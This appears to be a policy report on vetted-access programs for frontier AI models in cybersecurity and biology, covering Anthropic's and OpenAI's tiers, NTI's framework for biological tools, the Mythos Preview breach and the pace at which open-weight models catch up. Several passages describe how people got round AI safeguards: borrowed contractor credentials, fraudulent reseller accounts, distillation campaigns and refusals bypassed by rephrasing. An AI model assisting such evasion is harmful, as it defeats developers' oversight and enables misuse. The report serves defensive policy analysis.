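An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID, a description of their security work, and possibly a live selfie. This is a big change from April, when Anthropic itself chose each user of a Mythos model. Defense Access also gives independent researchers more access than the lower tier of OpenAI's Daybreak, which keeps the public safeguards on the newest models. But it does not cover exploit development, so researchers cannot use all of the new model's capabilities.

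Red Team Access requires evidence of a professional track record. A penetration-testing firm can offer a recognized accreditation, full membership in an international association of incident-response teams, or recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without these needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted document from its work. Anthropic can rely on judgments that accreditation bodies and clients have already made. Past work is probably the best available evidence of purpose, though relying on it favors established firms over new ones.

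Organizations in this tier must also attest that they use phishing-resistant logins and company-controlled devices, run background checks on staff, and limit outbound network traffic. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews applications for that tier with the US government.

Anthropic may reject even honest, secure applicants because it also considers whether a government could compel an organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Both policies aim to limit downstream access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and applicants who qualify only for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic considers the rest of their application.

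According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an organization that exceeds its seat limit loses access in all workspaces assigned to the program until it is back under the limit. Every administrator of the organization's developer account counts as a user. In the two upper tiers, an organization may add only members of the team it named in its application. A limit of 75 users leaves fewer accounts to steal and fewer people to question in an investigation, but it doesn't help identify which of the 75 might be dishonest.

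The program covers the Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos because a model's name is a poor guide to its danger, which depends on the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that with safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

### Access to the results only

A company can also benefit from Mythos without its staff using the model directly. Since August 21, Claude Security has used a Mythos model for its scans. A customer selects code to scan, and the product lists the flaws it finds, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix that a person must approve. Every company on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security. Other firms can build Mythos into their own defensive products if Anthropic approves each product and the firm accepts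 data retention. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do so. Customers cannot ask Claude Security to break into a live system, adapt an exploit to a particular victim, or plan what to do once inside.

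The results can still help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes build exploits from public reports of flaws or the patches that fix them. Its own tests suggest that this step has become easy. In one, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of crashes that an older Claude model had found in Firefox 147. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned them into full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, and the weaker Opus 5 succeeded in 131. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, so real attacks would be harder. Even so, a dishonest customer could take a finding from Claude Security to another model that is less capable than Mythos.

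The risk then depends largely on whose code the customer scans. Anthropic says Claude Security is for code the customer owns, but its announcement doesn't explain how it checks ownership. Anyone can copy an open-source project into a private repository, and a thief could do the same with stolen code. The added danger is probably modest now that the public can also search source code with Fable, but it was larger in August, when Fable 5 still blocked the harder searches.

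Anthropic's argument is therefore strong for exploits and live attacks, but weaker for finding flaws. Defenders who receive only a list of findings also lose the ability to ask Mythos to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and much of the backlog is already in checking findings.

### Thirty days of data

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on June 9 and covers all its Mythos-class models, including Fable. The rule is meant to reveal misuse that spans many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each review. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has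 flagged the material or the law requires keeping it.

Banks, hospitals and law firms often could not accept these terms. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the warnings go to the customer, which investigates them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm must now find staff for this work.

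The design works well when a rogue employee or a criminal with stolen access misuses the model, because the company wants to know and can question the people involved. It works poorly when the company itself is dishonest, because the warning goes to the culprit. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends its signal to OpenAI instead, so Anthropic's arrangement depends more on choosing the right customers.

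The system was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, organizations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos may use the verification program for internal work without storing any data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a similar temporary exemption for Fable, under which the real-time classifiers still apply and which Anthropic may withdraw.

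### The pause on general release

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In early December, the verification program was still taking applications, and all three tiers included Mythos 5.2.

The pause could make approval more valuable. A company that fails the vetting today can still use Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 and differs only where the safeguards intervene. If Anthropic gives its next model only to approved users during the pause, everyone else will have an older model, even for work unrelated to security. Approved users would then have a head start like the one the Glasswing partners had in April, and a wrongful rejection would harm an honest applicant considerably more than it does now.

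## Vetted access to biology models

Wrongly approving a single user could do more lasting harm in biology than in most kinds of hacking. Software makers can often patch a flaw within days of its discovery, but medicine has no equally fast response to a new disease. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) mentions an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda that the World Health Organization declared a public health emergency on May 17. No licensed vaccine existed for that strain. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to be able to produce new ones in 100 days. Even if it succeeds, an infection can spread widely in that time, and a pathogen already passing from person to person can't be taken back.

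Vetters have some advantages in biology. Someone who wants to misuse a model's text or designs still needs a laboratory, skill and materials, often including synthetic DNA, and many DNA makers screen their orders. Most legitimate users work for universities, companies or public laboratories, where biosafety staff supervise dangerous experiments. A developer can ask the institution whether a project exists and who is responsible for it. In cybersecurity, by contrast, independent researchers often have nobody to vouch for their work. However, biosafety staff mainly oversee laboratory work and may never hear of a project that exists only on a computer.

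An institution's backing is also weaker evidence of harmless intent than it seems. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. One group had ties to a military research institute, and another scientist had state funding. A check of their affiliations would probably have confirmed that they were real scientists. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar, told Gounder that it was impossible to tell from the cases whether the work was linked to a weapons program. Armies also study diseases to protect their own troops. To judge, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a program. A developer can look up publications but is poorly placed to find out what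 a government is doing in secret.

### What biologists get without approval

At first, Anthropic sent almost every biology question for Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company's tests had found that Fable could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". A filter can have trouble telling such a person from someone developing a live vaccine, who also has to grow the pathogen.

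In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifiers follow and reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85%. People can now ask about symptoms, lab results or a biology course with far fewer interruptions. But the 85% figure covers all users, most of whom are not virologists, and Anthropic still restricted dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. When it later opened a subscription plan for scientists, Anthropic confirmed that Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development, so biologists and chemists had to use the older Opus models for that work. They were probably missing something valuable, because the stronger models were already proposing new hypotheses and speeding up treatment development, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

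### The programs compared

OpenAI has several routes for biologists, and the names are easy to confuse. The table compares their published terms.

| OpenAI program | Who may apply | What OpenAI considers | What approval opens | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | Biosafety and security controls, intended use | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | No help with weaponization or other acute risks |
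| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, a purpose that fits the institution's mission | OpenAI's mainline models for biology work | Only the uses in the approved application |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organizations doing advanced life-science research, select US government and allied partners | For government partners, an approved public-health or biodefense mission | A specialized life-science model | For government partners, work on the approved mission |
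| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide | Whether the project is defensive and has a clear public benefit | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind and launch support | Defensive applications |

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can considerably hinder researchers doing beneficial work. It also explains more clearly than OpenAI's other pages what remains blocked after approval. The Rosalind Biodefense announcement and the application terms for Trusted Access do not list the requests that the models still refuse, so applicants cannot tell beforehand whether approval will cover their planned experiment.

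OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* says approved uses may include vaccine and drug development, diagnostics, genomics and supervised teaching. It puts much of the responsibility on the applicant's institution, which must have channels for reporting misconduct and controls against dishonest insiders, such as regular access reviews. The institution must also name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the program, and it must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These duties suit a field in which a trained employee is a more plausible danger than a stranger with a stolen password. A person working alone cannot supervise insiders, which explains why OpenAI excludes individuals from this program but admits them to the lower tier of its cybersecurity program.

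OpenAI refers organizations that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind. On May 29, 2026, it extended the model to government partners and started the sponsored program for developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* presents both as ways to give defenders an advantage. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first developers, is testing GPT-Rosalind in a system that screens DNA orders. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how such tools could help its scientists choose candidates for medical countermeasures. A head start is probably most useful for screening, early detection and planning, because teams can finish tools for these tasks before an outbreak begins. Even if a model helps scientists find a vaccine candidate quickly, the vaccine still has to go through trials and manufacturing.

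Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program is meant to let life-science professionals use Mythos-class models for research and development, including work that Fable blocks. When Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants, it gave no admission criteria but promised to share more and expand access soon. The government's involvement distinguishes the program from OpenAI's programs. Anthropic also reviews cybersecurity applications with the government, but only for the highest tier.

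### NTI's framework for biological tools

These programs cover models that answer questions in ordinary language, including one built for the life sciences. Biologists also use narrower tools, which developers train on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a plan for controlling access to these tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is based on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people, and a workshop.

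To place a tool at one of four levels, a developer first asks how far it could help someone cause harm. The framework lists possible kinds of misuse for eight categories of tool, adapted from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. The developer then considers whether other features increase the risk. A tool may belong at a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

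The required checks depend on the level and on how the developer provides the tool. Carter and Butchello allow checks one level lighter for API access, because a developer can monitor API users but not people who have downloaded the full model.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A tool that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
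| 2, low | A broad model of protein or genetic sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A design tool for one virus used in gene therapy, unlikely to work for others | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

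The checks for each group of users add to those for the group before:

- To confirm that users are identifiable and legitimate, the developer checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
- To confirm a reason for access, it also checks identity more thoroughly, for instance by video call or government ID, and looks for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. Users should complete training on preventing misuse if a course exists.
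- To confirm a specific project, it also examines the plans, which may involve funding documents, evidence of institutional oversight, or a call to a colleague who knows about the work.

The developer must also control what happens after approval. At level 2, the license should allow users to share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, the license should forbid sharing, and the developer may ask for a signature on the license instead of a click. With API access, the developer can monitor the number and pattern of requests, screen the requests for worrying features, and question unusually heavy users.

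The framework usefully distinguishes between using a model and owning a copy. A student can learn from a hosted tool at level 2 without proving anything, while someone who wants to keep the model must give a name. But at level 4 the framework still lets a well-documented project obtain a copy of the full model. Carter and Butchello accept this because other scientists need access to test and build on published work, but it means the developer can no longer monitor the tools that most need it. They also suggest a protected computing environment where researchers can work with the full model but cannot export it, which seems the better default for level 4.

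Grading is the least settled part. Assessing a tool properly requires knowing how weapons programs work and where they get stuck, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers lack access to such expertise. Two honest teams could therefore put similar tools at different levels. The proposed user checks are also less strict than those DNA makers apply to their riskiest orders, for which they often require signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer.

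### Why design tools are harder to gate

A company that runs a chatbot already has accounts, billing records, lawyers and staff who can review applications. A university group may consist of a professor and a few students, and the student who built its tool may leave within a year or two. Some developers could run an email check on each user, but many would struggle to keep up even that. Hosting an API costs money for as long as the tool is in use, and small organizations also pay legal fees because these tools have no standard license.

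Most journals and many funders require researchers to make data and tools openly available when they publish, so developers who want to restrict access may have to negotiate an exception or lose the chance to publish there. Withholding only the trained parameters may not help, because a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model from the published code and data.

Restricted release is still possible. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but gives the parameters only to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. Microsoft and a biosecurity organization set up tiered access to the data and tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences could evade DNA screening. Both developers had resources that most university groups lack. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend shared platforms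 that would host tools and vet users for many developers, and they ask funders to provide free or cheap computing to those who follow the rules. That could remove much of the cost, but a platform controls access only to the tools that developers choose to put there. No US government policy requires developers to assess biological models for major vulnerabilities, as Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out in September.

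### Restricting the data instead

Another way to limit these tools is to control their training data. In early 2026, a group of health-security and life-science experts called for safeguards on high-risk data, such as information about human pathogens that could give new models dangerous abilities. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for NTI, supported the proposal. Without such controls, a malicious group could train a similar model on the same data, even if the original developer had vetted its users carefully.

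The proposal would set tiers of protection according to risk. Some data would remain open to everyone, the riskiest would have the most protection, and intermediate levels would cover the rest. Yassif does not set the boundaries and leaves open whether the controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range. A narrow rule would affect fewer scientists but might miss other data from which a model could learn something similar.

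The main objection is that such controls slow open science. Researchers check each other's results by examining the underlying data, and often combine datasets from many sources. If each source has its own application and license, a project can lose weeks before it begins, a delay that matters most during an outbreak. Yassif accepts part of the objection, because removing already public data would probably be futile and would harm research and public-health systems that depend on it. The controls would therefore apply to the very large datasets that scientists will generate in the coming years.

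That makes the burden more acceptable, but the benefit depends on how much future models need the new data. Yassif expects most of those models' training data to come from work that nobody has done yet. If developers can get similar abilities from existing public data, the controls will delay honest researchers without stopping many others. Light controls have a precedent in GISAID, an international database of influenza and other virus sequences, which requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. A similar requirement for the lower tiers would probably take most scientists little time, although it would exclude people without an institution.

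### Researchers the programs leave out

Small laboratories can apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access, but a team of four may find it hard to appoint someone to monitor insider threats or to separate the duties of privileged staff. Unaffiliated scientists have no regular route in because only organizations can apply. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favor established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person instead of an automated check to judge the evidence. They would let an applicant without publications offer a reasonable explanation instead, which helps honest applicants with unusual backgrounds but could also help a convincing liar.

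Rosalind Biodefense offers the most to teams with little money because OpenAI sponsors their access, and it accepts applications worldwide. But it supports defensive tools with a clear public benefit, so a small laboratory studying ordinary virology may not qualify. The government route is for US and allied partners, so a health ministry elsewhere may have to rely on an international organization such as CEPI, to which OpenAI has given access for vaccine work, including work on the Ebola outbreak.

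Anthropic offers scientists more financial help than access to restricted capabilities. It opened 10,000 places on its plan for scientists, with standard subscriptions free for a year and larger ones at $15 a month. Registrants must lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution, but they can then add other lab members. Any researcher, affiliated or not, can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) highlighted 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners in the credit program. None of these offers lifted the biology safeguards.

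Some scientists also live in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. In the cases Gounder describes, some researchers used hidden connections, false accounts or intermediaries to reach the models. One expert told Gounder that they could be legitimate scientists seeking the help their American and European colleagues already had. Other researchers may avoid vetting even where they qualify. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

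## How restricted capabilities reach people who were not vetted

A developer can choose its customers carefully and still lose control of who uses its model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview.

### The Mythos Preview breach

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, and went on using it regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg published the story on April 21, relying on documents and a person who feared reprisal. The group belonged to a chat channel that gathers information on unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the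 access was real.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one forum member worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used this person's credentials. The outsiders therefore seem to have gained access through a contractor hired to test the model rather than through one of the partners chosen to defend software with it.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. In late April, VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings since, and it did not mention the breach when it announced in June that it was expanding Project Glasswing.

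Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity, and its members reportedly described themselves as curious. That may be true, but they had reason to say so even if it were false. If it is true, it helps explain how the group could use the model for two weeks, because monitors that look for attacks have little to flag when users ask only for ordinary work. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests but does not prove that the company learned of the breach from journalists.

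### Insiders, shared accounts and resale

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, was not surprised. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Lindner estimates that thousands of people at the partner companies had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each of $n$ people has a small chance $p$ of letting an outsider in, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

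$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is about 95% with 3,000 people and about 7% with 75, the limit Anthropic later set for each organization in its middle tier. But 40 organizations with 75 users each add up to 3,000 people, so seat limits do much less to protect a program that keeps admitting organizations.

Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random forum could get it. This goes further than the evidence, because the forum had a member with inside access, and its success doesn't show that anyone else found a similar way in. Still, an intelligence service could also recruit a contractor, and it would probably keep its access secret rather than demonstrate it to Bloomberg as the forum did.

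Stolen and borrowed passwords look much the same to the developer, because in both cases someone who wasn't approved logs in with valid credentials. Security keys stop most thieves, but they don't stop an employee from lending out a session or running requests for someone else. This is one reason usage agreements forbid sharing.

People who were not vetted can also buy access from resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes commercial services that open large numbers of accounts under false pretenses and sell access to them. There is demand for this in China because Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially there. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It spread its traffic across Anthropic's interface and outside cloud platforms, and when Anthropic banned an account, the operators replaced it with a new one.

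These accounts gave access to the models Anthropic sold to the public, before Mythos existed. The number indicates how easily fraudsters can defeat light checks, but it doesn't measure how many would pass the vetting for a restricted tier. Anthropic's list of the routes fraudsters most often exploited to set up accounts is directly relevant to the tiers, because it includes the company's security research programs, along with education and startup accounts. A program that offers better terms to a deserving group gives outsiders a reason to pose as members. Anthropic responded by strengthening verification on all these routes.

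### Copying and theft

Some of the resellers' customers wanted to copy the model through distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model on them. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

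That comes to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Many of the prompts also looked harmless individually. Repetition revealed the campaigns, with tens of thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and ran on synchronized schedules. The prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still copying. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

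Anthropic has an interest in this account because it sells the product that the laboratories copied and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. The counts of accounts and exchanges come from its own records and are probably reliable. It is harder to check its claim that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on copying.

Trusted-access tiers should make restricted capabilities harder to copy, because a copier can learn only from the answers it receives. If the public version of a model refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few exploits to train on. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, may be an example. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the best answers of Claude Fable, the public model whose filters block most hacking requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by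 a wide margin* suggests that this copying might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyber ones. Even if that guess is right, the protection would be partial. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking skill to general coding ability, which a copier can learn from harmless programming answers.

A thief who took the model's weights (its parameters) would not need to copy its answers. The thief could run the model privately, with no account for the developer to close, and train away its refusals. In a recent intrusion at Anthropic, outside researchers at a firm called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into the company's internal systems, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some data in its sales, human resources and IT systems, including Slack messages, but Anthropic said they did not reach model weights,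 source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and shut down the access that day. Companies normally guard their weights more closely than this kind of data, so the case is weak evidence of how hard the weights would be to steal. It does show that an AI agent can now find a way into internal systems in less than a day, even at a company with strong reasons to keep intruders out.

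### Rivals catch up

Better vetting and security can make all these routes harder to use, but they don't stop a competitor from training a similar model. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview in cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which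 it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The two models were almost level on shorter tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest ones every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth after AISI lifted a cap on how much text the model could process.

By July, four closed models on public sale had completed "The Last Ones", and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. These figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the scores reflect what an approved user might get rather than what the public gets.

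Google has probably also caught up. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of general ability, but general ability is only a rough guide to hacking skill. Moonshot followed in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models level on three new ranges with stronger defenses than the old ones. Neither completed the hardest range. Anthropic's prediction therefore looks sound, although it was too cautious about the fastest rivals. Only two or three companies have caught up so far, not the "many" Anthropic predicted, but the period it named has only just begun.

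It matters a great deal to defenders whether a rival that catches up also restricts access. OpenAI, like Anthropic, keeps its most permissive models for approved users, so its progress added a second controlled source of the same capability. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so anyone can now download a model that matches Mythos 5 as of June.

### How far open-weight models trail

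Evaluators measure the gap by giving an open-weight model a set of tasks, finding the closed model that did about equally well, and counting the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) applied this method in July to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that CAISI judged to be probably the best open-weight model on cyber when it came out. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On the longer ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. AISI trusts the second figure less because it has few ranges. But a range resembles a real attack more closely than a short task does, so the longer gap may be more relevant.

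*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3, using an index built by the research group Epoch AI. The gap in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI put it at four months on average from January 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December.

| Source | When | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap to closed models |
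|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | "Broadly held" since July |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | General | Best available | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

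Months of delay can be converted into a difference in ability. AISI estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, a model that is $L$ months behind can handle tasks

$$2^{-L/4.7}$$

times as long as the best model can. Four months behind gives 0.55 and seven months gives 0.36, so an open-weight model could manage tasks between about a third and a half as long as those the leading closed models can. The trend is shaky, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both landed well above it. After such a jump, the same number of months means a larger difference in ability, and the months are all that AISI's comparison of release dates captures.

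The gap between open and closed models can also close abruptly. In July, Kimi K3 completed the test "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on flaws in Chrome's engine for running web programs, it never produced an exploit that let attackers run code of their choice on the target. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI reasonably concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind. Its successor, released in October, matched a closed model from June. Anyone who had planned around the July result would have had about three months before it was out of date.

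Cost does little to slow attackers down. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Refusals did little to hinder the tests either. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

### How long the head start lasts

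A tier can give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can download a similar model. The length of this head start depends on how quickly rivals catch up and when each defender gets access. If the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights marks the end of the head start, the first Glasswing partners had about seven months, from April to November. The organizations that joined in June had about five. A security team that applied for a Mythos model through Anthropic's verification program on October 6, when Anthropic opened that route, had less than two months, minus the time its application took. The head start for Mythos Preview itself may have been shorter, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a later model and another open-weight model may have matched Mythos Preview sooner.

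The head start also doesn't protect users until the fixes reach their machines, because attackers can build exploits from published fixes. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned them into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is half a year behind the best closed models, but it could still build the exploits because someone else had already done the hard part, which was finding the flaws. Defenders who find thousands of flaws with a restricted model but are slow to deliver the published fixes may therefore be helping attackers who have only a weaker model.

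It is not yet clear how well defenders have used their time. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize, but also guessed that work on repairs had sped up behind the scenes. Emergency responders were strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. Both readings fit the facts, because disclosures rise when either defenders or attackers search harder.

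A developer can estimate roughly when open-weight models will match its next release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to its first customers on November 5, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, someone will publish a comparable open-weight model between March and June 2027. AISI warns that the gap may change, and its figures cover only cybersecurity, so they can't be used to estimate a date for biology. The developer has little influence over when a comparable model is published, but it can decide how soon to admit the organizations whose repairs take longest, such as makers of industrial equipment and volunteer-run software projects. Each month their applications wait leaves them one month less to make repairs before then.

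## The US government's 2026 limits on who may use frontier models

Until June 2026, American AI companies themselves decided who could use their strongest models. The announcement of Mythos Preview in April changed the White House's attitude. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the administration, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Within two months, the administration had intervened in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI.

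### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the White House had invited technology executives to an earlier signing but canceled it hours beforehand, after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and others. The most prominent objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. A narrower concern was that voluntary review could become mandatory licensing. The version Trump signed cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

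The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide, so a model that was dangerous mainly in biology would apparently fall outside the order. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to select "trusted partners" for early access. Under the order, these are the 30 days before release to the other trusted partners, which may come well before the public gets the model. News reports often describe them instead as the 30 days before public release.

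Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers' own programs have the most trouble reaching these defenders. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person could use the Fable or Mythos models, which Anthropic had launched that week. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

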